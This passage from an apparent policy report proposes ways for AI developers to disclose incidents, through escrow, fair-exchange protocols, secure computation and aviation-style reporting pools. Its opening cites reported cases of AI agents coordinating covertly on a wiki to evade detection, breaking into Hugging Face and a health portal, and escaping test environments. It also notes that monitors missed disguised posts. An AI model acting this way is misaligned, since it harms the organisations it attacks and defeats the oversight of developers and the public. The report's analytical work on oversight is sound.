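| 5 September | OpenAI acknowledges the incident |

OpenAI may have been silent before 21 June because the staff responsible had not noticed the posts, but after that somebody at the company almost certainly knew. The researchers found 13 new internet addresses, registered to OpenAI, whose users browsed the wiki the way people do, and the agents stopped a day after the first of these visits. This evidence is circumstantial, and OpenAI has not said what it knew or when (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). If the researchers are right, the company kept quiet for nearly eleven weeks.

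OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment as a research question, to cover in publications such as the documents that accompany new models, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). This explanation doesn't quite fit any of the three reasons for silence. Better monitoring would not have changed the outcome, because a developer can notice an event, write it up internally and still publish nothing if it classes the event as research rather than as an incident.

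After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says it refused to answer, which came close to a test of the unravelling argument. Anyone who took the refusal to mean yes would have been right. But companies also refuse such questions on legal advice, and a correct guess would not have told other developers what had happened or how to prevent it. A developer that says nothing in public may also have told someone privately. On 7 September, the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when it had arrived.

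The researchers had unusually good evidence because the wiki keeps almost all its edits and publicly logs visitors' addresses, but they couldn't read the agents' internal reasoning or tell whether the tasks were for training or testing. Volunteers on a chat server called Swarmchasers have since traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including one for a high school chemistry class. They can read the posts but can't link the activity on most of the new sites to any company, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

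News-based databases are a poor substitute for a developer's own records. The OECD's incident monitor has two entries for the wiki incident, both with AI-generated summaries. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the start of the incident to May 2023, and *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates it to spring 2024. Anyone using the monitor to count a developer's incidents in 2026 would miss this one, and might count it twice in earlier years.

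### Checking a developer that reports nothing

An auditor can find both hidden and unnoticed incidents if the developer kept logs and internal messages and lets the auditor see them. OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research to examine the Hugging Face breach, but set the terms itself. Nolan reports that they had only a few days on site and that their review covered roughly the week of the breach. Posting on the wiki had mostly stopped almost three weeks earlier. In *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, Mowshowitz (2026) accuses OpenAI of keeping the wiki episode out of the review. A company spokesperson told Reuters that the episode was unrelated to the breach and would not have belonged in a report on it.

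Both could be true, which is a good reason not to let the developer choose the period an auditor examines. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Nolan that groups like METR also have to stay on good terms with OpenAI, because it can withdraw their access. If several rival developers jointly appointed an auditor and gave it a contractual right to the records, it would depend less on any one of them.

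Minimum monitoring standards help developers find incidents that nobody has noticed. OpenAI, for example, has used AI models to search past conversations in which users' mood worsened, to see whether ChatGPT had misbehaved. A pledge could require similar searches of agents' logs. But a monitor that checked only for ordinary attempts to post could have missed the wiki agents, whose posts looked like requests to read. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for its customers, warns that its monitoring can miss problems and can flag legitimate activity. Staff also have to act on the alerts, which OpenAI's on-call team did not do in June. Monitoring standards also don't prevent a developer from hiding what its monitors find.

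Random inspection is good at finding widespread behaviour but can easily miss rare events. Suppose each of Anthropic's three incidents had happened in a separate test run, out of the 141,006 that it reviewed. An inspector who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 2% chance of finding at least one incident, and would have had to read about 89,000 for a 95% chance. If 1% of runs had involved posting on a wiki, reading 300 would have given a 95% chance of finding an example.

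To find hidden incidents, an inspector would do better to sample the alerts a developer has already investigated. In the earlier example of developers that deal with each other every year, a patient developer kept reporting if it had at least a 28% chance of being caught hiding an incident. Reading a random 30% of alert files would meet that threshold, but only for incidents that had set off an alert.

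Whistleblowers, by contrast, can reveal only what somebody inside already knows. OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. According to Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum*, Reuters also reported that some staff who wanted to investigate met resistance, including from the company's legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. The published accounts don't show whether any employee would have spoken up if outsiders had not found the wiki first. A confidential channel to the auditor would let staff report an incident before outsiders discover it, and the auditor could check their claims against the logs.

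People outside the company sometimes notice an incident first. The wiki's moderator spotted the posts 19 days before the first visitors from OpenAI, and Hugging Face detected its own intrusion. But the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into did not notice the intrusions. The Australian government did not learn until September that an OpenAI agent had hacked a national health portal in June, according to CPO Magazine. Affected parties also cannot detect near misses that never leave a developer's own systems.

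Outside reports can still help an auditor estimate how many incidents a developer has missed. Suppose a developer has recorded 20 incidents that affected outsiders, outsiders have reported 10, and 5 appear on both lists. The developer recorded half of the incidents that outsiders reported. If it recorded half of all such incidents, there were 40 in total, and 15 are on neither list. The true number is probably higher, because a conspicuous incident is likely to end up on both lists.

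A penalty for late discovery can give a developer a reason to look for incidents, as long as it applies whether or not the developer knew about them. If it applied only to deliberate concealment, not looking would be the safest policy. Suppose there is an even chance that a developer has had an incident, searching costs 1, and reporting an incident costs 5. Searching and reporting then cost 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5 on average. If the developer doesn't search and outsiders have a 20% chance of uncovering any incident, discovery must cost the developer more than 35 in total to make searching worthwhile. With a 50% chance, the threshold is 14.

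The penalty should spare old incidents that a developer finds and reports itself. Otherwise, Anthropic would have risked a penalty by looking back through its logs in July. But a developer could abuse that exemption by withholding an incident and later claiming to have just discovered it, so an auditor would need to check the discovery date against internal messages. OpenAI gave discovery dates for cases it published on 16 September. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists at least two that the company had discovered on 25 May, more than sixteen weeks earlier. The penalty would not help with incidents that nobody finds.

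The model clause requires a developer to record its incidents and let an auditor inspect the record, but it doesn't require the developer to look for any. A developer with no monitoring could honestly hand over a blank record. The following addition would close that gap, at the price of more storage and much more intrusive audits:

> The developer will keep complete logs of its models' tests and internal use for two years and run the monitoring listed in the annex. It will give the auditor, on request, any log, alert or internal message from any date. Employees and outsiders may report suspected incidents directly to the auditor. If anyone else finds an incident before the developer has recorded it, the developer will pay the sum set in the annex, whether or not it knew of the incident.

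## How escrow can release reports together

An auditor can check that developers A and B have both recorded their incidents, but one of them still has to send its report first. If A goes first, B can read A's report and send nothing back. Agreeing to send both reports at noon doesn't help, because B can wait for A's to arrive. They could swap reports a page at a time, but whoever has to send the last page can withhold it, and that page might explain the cause.

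Escrow solves this problem by having a third party collect the two reports and forward them only once it has both. Neither developer can then read the other's report without submitting its own.

### Why two developers need a third party

Computer scientists call this problem fair exchange. An exchange is fair if each party gets the other's item or neither does. Torabi Dashti and Mauw, in *Fair Exchange*, recount arguments by Even and Yacobi in 1980 and Rabin in 1981 that two parties can't guarantee a fair exchange on their own if either might cheat. Suppose A and B follow a fixed sequence of messages, after which each can read the other's report. The argument then goes as follows:

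1. At the start, neither developer can read the other's report, and at the end both can.
2. A becomes able to read B's report only when a message from B arrives, and B becomes able to read A's only when a message from A arrives.
3. Each message goes to only one of them, so one developer must get there before the other.
4. Suppose B gets there first. B can stop sending messages at that point, and A never receives what it still needs.

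Some message always puts one developer ahead, however long the sequence or strong the encryption. The developers can keep this advantage small by exchanging encrypted reports and then revealing the keys one binary digit at a time. If B stops early, it is at most one digit ahead, so A has at most twice as many keys left to try. But this method takes many messages and favours whichever developer has more computing power for guessing the remaining digits. *A fair protocol for signing contracts* instead defines fairness by probability, so that once B has A's signature, A is almost certain to get B's. Its protocol still relies on a trusted third party.

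An exchange can also fail when nobody cheats. Pagnia and Gärtner showed in 1999, according to Torabi Dashti and Mauw, that no protocol between two parties can guarantee fairness if messages can take any length of time and either party's computer might crash. If B's report doesn't arrive, A can't tell whether B's computer has crashed or the message is late, so A doesn't know when to give up.

Sometimes the parties to an exchange can make cheating pointless. In one of Torabi Dashti and Mauw's examples, a taxi passenger tears a €100 note in two, gives the driver half and promises the other half on arrival. The passenger has already lost the money and gains nothing by keeping the second half. This wouldn't work for incident reports, because a developer that withholds its report avoids the embarrassment of sharing it.

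These arguments also leave out the courts. A and B are identifiable companies, so A could sue B for breaking a contract to share. But a court can't make B's engineers forget A's report, and it would struggle to set damages for a report that A has never seen. A contract makes B less likely to cheat, but only escrow prevents B from getting A's report without handing over its own.

### Calling on the third party only in a dispute

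A third party that handles every exchange can become a bottleneck. In *Optimistic Fair Exchange of Digital Signatures*, Asokan, Shoup and Waidner present a protocol that needs a third party only if somebody cheats or a computer crashes. Such protocols are called optimistic because they assume that most exchanges will go well. Asokan and colleagues had electronic cheques and airline tickets in mind, but two developers could use the same method to sign a disclosure pledge without either being bound first.

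The exchange takes four messages in the general form that Torabi Dashti and Mauw describe. Developer A sends developer B a promise, B sends one back, and then each sends its actual signature. In the version by Asokan and colleagues, the promise contains the information needed to recover the signature, encrypted so that only the third party can open it. The recipient can check that the promise is genuine without opening it. The table shows what each developer can do if a message does not arrive.

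| Missing message | Who is waiting | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| A's promise | B | Walk away |
| B's promise | A | Ask the third party to cancel the exchange |
| A's signature | B | Ask the third party to recover A's signature |
| B's signature | A | Ask the third party to recover B's signature |

The third party must record which request came first. If A has already cancelled, the third party refuses to recover A's signature for B. If B asked first, A can no longer cancel, but A gets B's signature. Earlier protocols used time limits, which could leave an honest party waiting too long or give it too little time to protect itself. Under the protocol by Asokan and colleagues, either party can end the exchange fairly at any time by contacting the third party.

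Optimistic exchange is harder to use for incident reports. Torabi Dashti and Mauw cite a proof that the method fails unless the third party can either produce B's item or cancel A's if B cheats. Nobody can cancel a report that B has read. The third party could recover B's report if B had sent an encrypted copy beforehand, but a computer can't check whether an encrypted report is honest the way it can check a signature.

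For four developers sharing reports every three months, it's simpler to have the third party handle every exchange. An auditor could instead certify the encrypted reports, and the developers could then exchange keys directly, calling on the third party only if somebody withheld a key. But this would save them very little work.

### Allegation escrows

*Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) studies escrow as a way to help people who are afraid to speak first. An information escrow holds a person's information and releases it only to recipients and under conditions set in advance. The paper's main proposal is an allegation escrow for victims of sexual harassment. A victim who complains alone may face retaliation or disbelief, so she deposits her complaint with an escrow agent, who forwards it only if someone else deposits a complaint about the same person.

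A depositor doesn't know whether hers is the first complaint or the one that will trigger the release. Matching complaints are also more believable, because the later depositor can't have copied a complaint she hasn't seen, unless the two colluded.

Ayres and Unkovic simulate a university where some professors each harass one to four students. Their inputs are largely guesses based on informal conversations with professors and students. If 10% of victims would complain directly without an escrow, offering one raises the average chance that a harassing professor is investigated from 27.3% to 31.2%. But if 70% would complain directly, the chance falls slightly, from 94.6% to 93.8%, because some victims put complaints in escrow that they would otherwise send straight to the authorities. An escrow is therefore most useful when few people would speak up without it.

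Many deposits never get a match. In the first simulation, each victim has about a 14% chance of using the escrow, and 74% of the deposits stay sealed. If release requires three complaints instead of two, 97.1% stay sealed.

Other kinds of escrow have had very different results. In 2004, 773 people at Yale used one to submit 5,143 names of people they were interested in. It found 856 mutual matches, which accounted for about a third of the names submitted. Nebraska offered people in lawsuits an escrow that would settle a case if the two sides' settlement offers overlapped. People deposited 252 offers, but only one case settled this way, apparently because the other side usually made no offer.

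Like the victims, developers fear being the first to report, and a sealed deposit would also give them an early, dated record of what happened. Ayres and Unkovic want the agent to be legally separate from the university or employer, so that neither can press it for information. Similarly, no single developer should employ or control the agent that holds its rivals' reports.

The matching rule would work badly for developers. Complaints about the same professor make each other more believable, but an incident at one developer does little to confirm an incident at another. If the agent released only reports of similar incidents, a report of a new kind of accident would stay sealed because nobody else had experienced one, even though other developers might badly need to know about it. The agent should therefore count how many developers have deposited reports, whatever the reports contain.

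Releasing reports together also protects developers less than it protects victims. It stops customers from singling out one developer for reporting, but each developer is still responsible for its own break-ins, and a prosecutor could subpoena four developers instead of one.

Escrow could also delay reports that developers would otherwise have published. Anthropic disclosed its three incidents six days after finding them, but if an escrow had been available, it might have waited to release them alongside its rivals' reports. Depositors should therefore remain free to publish at any time. Ayres and Unkovic's design likewise lets victims turn a sealed complaint into a direct one whenever they choose.

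### An escrow for four developers

Suppose developers A, B, C and D agree to exchange reports every three months if at least three of them take part. They use the auditor from the model clause and a separate escrow agent. The procedure, which is invented, has six steps:

1. *Common template.* Each developer fills in the same form for every incident and near miss it discovered that quarter. The form asks for the dates of the event and its discovery, what the system did, what it was authorised to do, the harm, the cause and the fix. A developer with no incidents states that on the form.
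2. *Sealed deposit.* The auditor checks the forms against the developer's records. The developer then encrypts them, sends the encrypted file to the agent and gives the key to the auditor. All files are the same size, so their length reveals nothing.
3. *Fingerprint and timestamp.* The agent computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the encrypted file, adds the date and time, and returns both to the developer in a signed receipt.
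4. *Threshold check.* At the deadline, the agent counts the developers that have deposited certified files. Nobody else learns the count before then.
5. *Simultaneous release.* If at least three developers have deposited, the agent sends all the encrypted files and fingerprints to every depositor. A day later, the auditor sends them all the keys at the same time.
6. *Return or destruction.* If fewer than three have deposited, the auditor destroys the keys and the agent deletes the files. Developers keep their own copies and can deposit them again next quarter.

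A fingerprint is a short string of characters computed from a file. Changing a single comma produces a different string, and nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same fingerprint. B therefore can't read A's report and tone down its own without being caught. If the agent swaps or alters a file, the developer can use its receipt to prove the change. Torabi Dashti and Mauw describe protocols in which a cheated party can likewise prove the third party's misconduct to a court, which gives the third party a reason to act honestly.

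The agent fingerprints the encrypted file because a fingerprint of the readable text might reveal a short report. A rival could compute the fingerprint of a likely text, such as "no incidents", and see whether it matched.

The threshold strongly affects how many reports stay sealed. The table shows the chance that the agent releases A's report after A deposits it, assuming each developer decides independently whether to deposit.

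| Chance that each other developer deposits | Threshold of two | Threshold of three | Threshold of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14%, as in the first harassment simulation | 36% | 5% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 88% | 50% | 13% |
| 80% | 99% | 90% | 51% |

A threshold of three works well only if developers are fairly likely to deposit reports. Unlike harassment victims, developers can sign a contract that obliges them to deposit a report every quarter, even if they have had no incidents. The threshold then protects developers that keep the contract when others break it. If everyone normally deposits, nobody can infer from a deposit that a developer has had an incident.

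Each developer could choose its own threshold, as with the pledges described earlier, but Ayres and Unkovic prefer a single threshold for everyone, partly because depositors might not understand why their reports were still sealed. In their example, five people ask in turn for groups of at least 4, 99, 2, 3 and 4. The agent releases nothing until the fifth deposit, even though the third person asked for only one other person to join them.

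### What could go wrong

C could deposit a report saying only that an agent behaved unexpectedly and staff fixed the problem, then receive three detailed reports in return. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner consider a simpler exchange, in which two strangers want to reveal their identities to each other at the same time. The strangers give a third party identity cards signed by a trusted issuer, which prevents them from altering the cards. Incident reports have no such issuer, and a fingerprint proves only that C hasn't changed its report since depositing it.

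The auditor therefore has to reject vague reports before developers seal them. This requires judgement, so developers will sometimes disagree with the result. Ayres and Unkovic accept a similar drawback by letting their agent hold back complaints that lack substance or were made in bad faith.

A might also omit an incident. The agent can't detect this, but the auditor may find the incident in A's records. To make entries harder to delete, each one could include the fingerprint of the entry before it, and A could send the latest fingerprint to the agent every week. Deleting an old entry would then break the chain. The chain can't reveal an incident that A never recorded, but if one comes to light later, the sealed report proves that A left it out.

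A leak could expose several developers at once. Because the agent has the encrypted files and the auditor has the keys, a thief would have to break into both. If each had a 2% chance of a breach in a given year, and the breaches were independent, the chance of both would be 0.04%. In practice, the danger is greater because the auditor's staff read the reports before the developers seal them. They should do this on the developers' premises and take no copies away. Encryption also can't prevent recipients from leaking the reports after the release.

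Even the number of deposits can help people guess who is involved. Ayres and Unkovic support publishing totals for large employers, but warn that an increase of one complaint at a small law school could alert a professor who had recently harassed someone. If only four developers take part, the escrow agent shouldn't publish a running count.

As with the pledges, one developer's withdrawal can take the total below the threshold and stop the release, so the contract should forbid withdrawals once a developer has deposited. Ayres and Unkovic slightly favour a similar rule barring withdrawals for one or two years. They worry that people would otherwise deposit complaints just to find out whether somebody else had, and withdraw them if nothing happened. But they concede that a ban might discourage people from depositing. A ban of at most three months should put developers off less.

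The hardest case is an urgent danger that can't wait for the other deposits. Suppose A finds a fault in a test environment that the other three developers also use, and the next escrow release is two months away. If each of the three has a 10% chance per month of having the same accident, the chance that at least one does before the release is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. If A warns them within three days, the chance of an accident before the warning is about 3%. The numbers are invented, but the danger is plausible, since Irregular's test environments were involved in break-ins by several developers' models in 2026.

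The developers therefore need a severity override, which would allow an urgent warning to go out whatever the number of deposits. They could add this clause to their agreement:

> If an incident is still causing harm, or could cause serious harm at another developer before the next release, the developer will immediately warn anyone in danger and inform the auditor within 24 hours. Within 48 hours of being informed, the auditor will tell the other signatories what to check and how to prevent the harm, without naming the developer. The auditor may also issue a warning on its own initiative. The full report will remain in escrow.

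The auditor needs the power to act on its own initiative because a developer has an incentive to play down its incidents. But the override might also discourage developers from telling the auditor about their most serious incidents. To limit this effect, the clause has the auditor release only practical advice and keep the developer's name and the full account sealed. But the anonymity is weak because each recipient can rule itself out, which leaves only three possible sources.

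### Totals without a trusted holder

Developers who don't trust anyone to hold their reports can still calculate totals using secure multi-party computation, a form of cryptography that produces a joint result from private inputs without revealing them. Suppose A, B, C and D had 3, 1, 0 and 6 incidents and want to know only the total. Each splits its number into four random-looking pieces, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. The pieces add up to the original number if everyone keeps only the last two digits of any sum, so that 203 counts as 3.

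| Developer and its number | Piece for A | Piece for B | Piece for C | Piece for D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 3 | 41 | 77 | 20 | 65 |
| B: 1 | 12 | 90 | 55 | 44 |
| C: 0 | 68 | 5 | 31 | 96 |
| D: 6 | 83 | 24 | 72 | 27 |
| Sum, ignoring hundreds | 4 | 96 | 78 | 32 |

Each developer adds up the pieces in its own column and announces the sum. The four sums add up to 210, so the total is 10. Nobody has seen enough pieces to work out another developer's number. More elaborate versions can calculate averages, compare numbers or count how many developers have seen a certain fault.

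Even this calculation has a problem with the last message, because D can wait for the other three sums, work out the total and then refuse to announce its own. But Torabi Dashti and Mauw cite a 1988 result that a group can carry out any joint calculation, including a fair exchange, if fewer than a third of its members cheat, every pair has a direct connection, and messages arrive on time. Four developers could therefore tolerate one cheat without a third party, but two or three couldn't tolerate any.

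Roughly, A splits the key to its encrypted report into three pieces and gives one to each of the other three developers, so that any two pieces are enough to rebuild the key. A single developer can't read the report early or block its release, but two acting together could read it early, so the arrangement still requires some trust.

MIT researchers tested secure computation on real companies' losses from cyberattacks. Companies had often refused to share such figures through a third party because someone could steal or accidentally disclose the data, according to Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most*. The MIT platform, SCRAM (Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement), does the calculation on encrypted data. Each company then uses its own secret key to help unlock the answer, but not the data behind it, according to MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize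 cybersecurity investments*.

Vumetric's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most* (2020) reports seven participants, but the abstract of the published paper, *SCRAM* (2020), reports six. All were large companies with sophisticated security and an executive in charge of it. They supplied encrypted information about their network defences and a list of every financial loss from cyberattacks over two years, including which defences had failed in each case.

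The researchers found that attackers had caused heavy losses by communicating through unauthorised ports, which are network entry points that companies are supposed to close. Every company had said it blocked these ports, so either the blocks didn't work properly or the companies had neglected them. The researchers also said two other areas needed further analysis: keeping a hardware inventory to limit access to authorised devices, and controlling traffic with tools such as firewalls.

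AI developers could use the same method to compare their safeguards with their incidents. They might find, for example, that most serious incidents happened at companies that had monitoring, perhaps because staff had let tests continue after an alert, as OpenAI's staff did before the Hugging Face breach. A pooled result could show this without identifying the companies.

SCRAM's results may not apply to other companies because they come from very few, all better prepared than most. Encryption also can't show whether a company entered its losses honestly. An incident count has the same weakness unless an auditor first checks each developer's number. A total also can't replace a report. If one developer learned that three of four had seen agents escape from a test environment, it might search its own logs, but it wouldn't know how the agents got out.

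With only four participants, the total can also reveal too much. In the example above, D can subtract its own 6 from the total of 10 and learn that the other three had 4 incidents between them. If A, B and C shared their numbers with each other, they could work out D's exactly. Readers could also work out D's number if the developers published one total without D and another with D shortly afterwards. The developers can reduce these risks by publishing only broad ranges or by limiting the calculation to a yes-or-no answer.

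Developers could also use such a calculation to find out whether enough of them were willing to share. Each would privately enter 1 if it was willing to disclose that quarter as long as two others did, and 0 otherwise. They would learn only whether the total had reached three, so if it fell short, an unwilling developer would not find out which of its rivals had been ready to disclose. A developer could still change its mind after a successful vote and not send its report, so all four should put their reports in escrow before voting.

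## How third-party custodians pool reports in other industries

Unlike an escrow agent, which forwards sealed reports once enough developers have deposited them, a custodian opens each report when it arrives. It asks the author about anything unclear, removes the details that show where the report came from, and passes on the lesson whether or not anyone else has reported. It can therefore warn others about a new kind of accident within days, but contributors have to trust the custodian's staff with everything they write.

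### One report's path through NASA

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) grew out of a crash in Virginia. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control clearance, descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

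The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, launched a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. Within four months it had agreed to let NASA receive the reports instead, because pilots would be more willing to write to an agency that could not punish them. NASA bars analysts and managers of the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) from also working for the FAA or an airline. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) calls ASRS the "gold standard" for voluntary systems run by a non-regulator. It adds that a regulator may not want many reports, since a long list of incidents can make the regulator look bad.

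In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, the pilot Gabriel Accascina describes a typical report. He was flying over California when another radio call garbled the controller's instruction to stay out of the airspace around a busy airport. He thought he had permission to enter and briefly flew through a corner of it. Nothing happened, but on a busier day the same garbled instruction could have caused a collision.

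FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* set out what happens to a report like his:

1. The pilot fills in a form, on paper or online. A strip at the top holds the pilot's name and contact details, and the rest describes the event.
2. NASA stamps the date on the form, and two analysts screen it within five working days. If it describes a crime, they send it to the Justice Department and the FAA. If it describes an accident, they send it to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. In both cases they leave the names in.
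3. If something is unclear, an analyst may telephone the pilot. NASA also combines reports of the same event, so the controller's version can end up in the same record as the pilot's.
4. NASA returns the strip to the pilot without keeping a copy, and deletes anything else that could identify the people involved.
5. If the analysts have chosen the report for full analysis, they classify the event under standard headings, check the result and add it to a public database. NASA then destroys the original.

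After NASA returns the identification strip to the pilot, its analysts can no longer ask the pilot questions. If they have a new question about the report after reading a similar one six months later, they can consult only their own record.

When a report describes a hazard that somebody could fix, NASA sends a de-identified alert to whoever is responsible. NASA can't order them to act, but some do. In 2023, after one alert, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted "X" so that pilots would not mistake closed pavement for a taxiway. After another, the FAA found that two of its charts showed a holding pattern differently and promised to correct the discrepancy. A third alert turned out to be about a single controller's mistake in Charlotte.

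From 1976 to the end of 2023, NASA received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 alerts, or about one alert for every 278 reports. The other reports still contribute to the database, research studies and a monthly newsletter that prints excerpts for other pilots to learn from.

### What the immunity covers

The returned strip is also a receipt, and it can save the pilot's licence. The FAA promises not to seek ASRS reports or use them for enforcement, apart from those about crimes and accidents. It may still learn of a violation in some other way, such as from a controller, and find the pilot at fault. But it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

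- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the pilot guilty of another violation in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that the report went to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of the day the pilot learned or should have learned of it.

Pilots have the strongest reason to file a report when somebody else has probably noticed their mistake. A pilot who thinks nobody saw it gains less from the receipt, though filing takes very little effort. The FAA says NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality, which also matters to pilots who think their mistake went unseen.

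These rules would have excluded most of the well-known AI incidents of 2026. A custodian that copied them would have had to treat the break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere as accidents, possible crimes or both, and forward the reports with the developer's name attached. It could have protected a report of agents that escaped a test environment but harmed nobody. Even for reports like that, a large company with several incidents a year would soon lose protection under the five-year rule if a regulator found it at fault for any of them.

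The FAA can also make this offer because it controls the penalty that pilots fear most. A developer fears lawsuits and lost customers at least as much as a regulator's fine, and a promise from the regulator would not protect it from those. In a comment on Accascina's article, Justin Philip Flores doubts that lawmakers would grant AI companies immunity at all after that summer's disclosures. He also points out that controllers can watch aircraft on radar, whereas the public learned of the AI incidents only when a company chose to speak. (Hugging Face, which announced its own intrusion, is an exception.)

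Wei and Heim would separate reporting that helps companies learn from reporting that holds them accountable. They find that few systems do both, because the two goals often call for opposite designs. On this view, an AI custodian should leave punishment to someone else, and a developer that reports to the custodian would still have to give the regulator whatever the law requires. Similarly, filing a report with ASRS does not replace any other report a pilot has to make.

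### Pools in which competitors contribute

ASRS collects reports mainly from individuals. Four other arrangements collect data from organisations, most of which compete with one another. Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) serves American aviation, and the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) serves carmakers. ORX, originally the Operational Riskdata eXchange Association, pools data on banks' losses from fraud, errors and system failures. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) serves the American nuclear industry. The aviation and car figures in the table come from the FAA's *Report on Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing* (2020), ASIAS itself, and *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* by NHTSA, the American road safety regulator.

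| | ASIAS | PARTS | ORX | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 7 airlines in 2007, now over 220 aircraft operators | Carmakers with about 80% of the US passenger market | Banks and other financial companies in many countries | All operators of US nuclear power plants |
| What they submit | Flight-recorder data and staff safety reports | Data on their vehicles | Individual losses above €20,000 | Reports of events at their plants, and access for inspectors |
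| Who sees what | Members see combined results, and each airline can compare itself with the average | The same, and the public sees some studies | Members see losses without the bank's name, and the public sees summaries | Members see reports and lessons, and the public sees very little |
| Reciprocity rule | None for safety findings, but an airline needs its own data for a comparison | The same for carmakers | Only contributors receive the pooled losses | All operators belong and contribute |
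| Funding | FAA | US Department of Transportation | Members | Members |
| Protection | Agreements forbid punitive use, and the data stays outside the FAA | The data stays outside NHTSA | Members' contracts | Contracts, and a court ruling that let the regulator withhold INPO reports |
| Volume | 31 million flight records and 500,000 safety reports by March 2020 | About 98 million vehicles in the second study | Hundreds of thousands of losses | Dozens of plants, each inspected about every two years |

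ASIAS and PARTS both use MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the American government. The airlines in ASIAS would not share sensitive data until MITRE and the other founders had agreed how to protect it. MITRE encrypts and removes details such as an aircraft's tail number before it combines an airline's flight data with radar tracks and staff reports. It can then reconstruct what happened at each stage of a flight. ASIAS members did not agree to combine data on individual flights until 2015, eight years after the programme began.

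The MITRE arrangements largely avoid the choice between excluding free-riders and wasting information. A carmaker outside PARTS can read its published studies, but MITRE's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* (2024) explains that each member also receives a private comparison with the average. MITRE can't make this comparison without the company's data, so only contributors can benefit from it. AI developers might value a similar comparison, such as how quickly they detect escaped agents, but it would be much easier to work out one developer's figure from an average of five than from an average of 45.

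Both arrangements limit what the custodian can investigate. A board of FAA and industry representatives authorises ASIAS's studies. PARTS makes decisions by consensus, with one vote for each member, including NHTSA. Carmakers had little reason to object to this rule when they joined, but it lets any one of them block a study that might embarrass it. Under the same rule, an AI developer could block the custodian from investigating a pattern of incidents even if that developer was responsible for most of them.

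ORX is the clearest example of a reciprocity rule. Banks had a strong reason to accept it because international banking rules adopted in the 2000s required banks that used their own risk models to take account of losses at other banks. A bank that has never lost a billion euros to a rogue trader still has to estimate the chance that it will. Regulators thus created demand for the pool without running it. Losses also go through a bank's accounts, which makes them harder to hide than an AI incident known only to a few engineers.

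INPO's origins are like those of ASRS. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling water. In March 1979, the same thing happened at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where the operators had not heard about Davis-Besse, and part of the reactor core melted. The industry founded INPO later that year. Besides holding reports, INPO sends teams that include staff from other plants to inspect each member. These teams look through a plant's records even if its operator reports little. INPO also rates each plant, and the industry's insurer takes the rating into account.

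All four custodians also have some protection against members that describe their own conduct too favorably. Aircraft record their flights automatically, police record car crashes, accountants record banks' losses and INPO sends inspectors. The nearest equivalent for AI is the log of what an agent did. But logs can expose trade secrets, so a developer would need to trust a custodian far more to share logs than to send a written account.

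### Evidence that the pools work

NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents ASRS has prevented. It says the system contributed to the rule against unnecessary cockpit conversation during critical phases of flight and to the development of collision-avoidance equipment, though other people also worked on both. The replies to ASRS alerts are better evidence, but a reply reporting a repainted sign, for example, shows only that somebody removed a hazard, not that the hazard would have caused an accident.

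ASIAS cannot have caused the 83% fall in the rate of fatal accidents on commercial flights cited on its history page, because the industry's safety team reported that fall in 2007, the year ASIAS began. The team has since used ASIAS data to choose safety measures. In 2014, after an analysis of aircraft straying from their departure routes, it adopted its first measures based entirely on ASIAS data, with no earlier accident or incident to prompt them. In 2022, after a decade of work on the risk of collisions at Denver, ASIAS's analysis helped persuade officials to angle one of the airport's approach paths away from a parallel runway. This account of ASIAS's influence also comes from ASIAS, though anyone can look up the new approach path.

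The strongest evidence of the system's limits comes from the airspace near Reagan National Airport in Washington, where an army helicopter and an airliner collided on 29 January 2025, killing 67 people. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) cites an ASIAS review which found that pilots had filed 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport from February 2020 to October 2024. Automatic tracking data showed far more, with a helicopter and an aeroplane coming within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other an average of 390 times a month.

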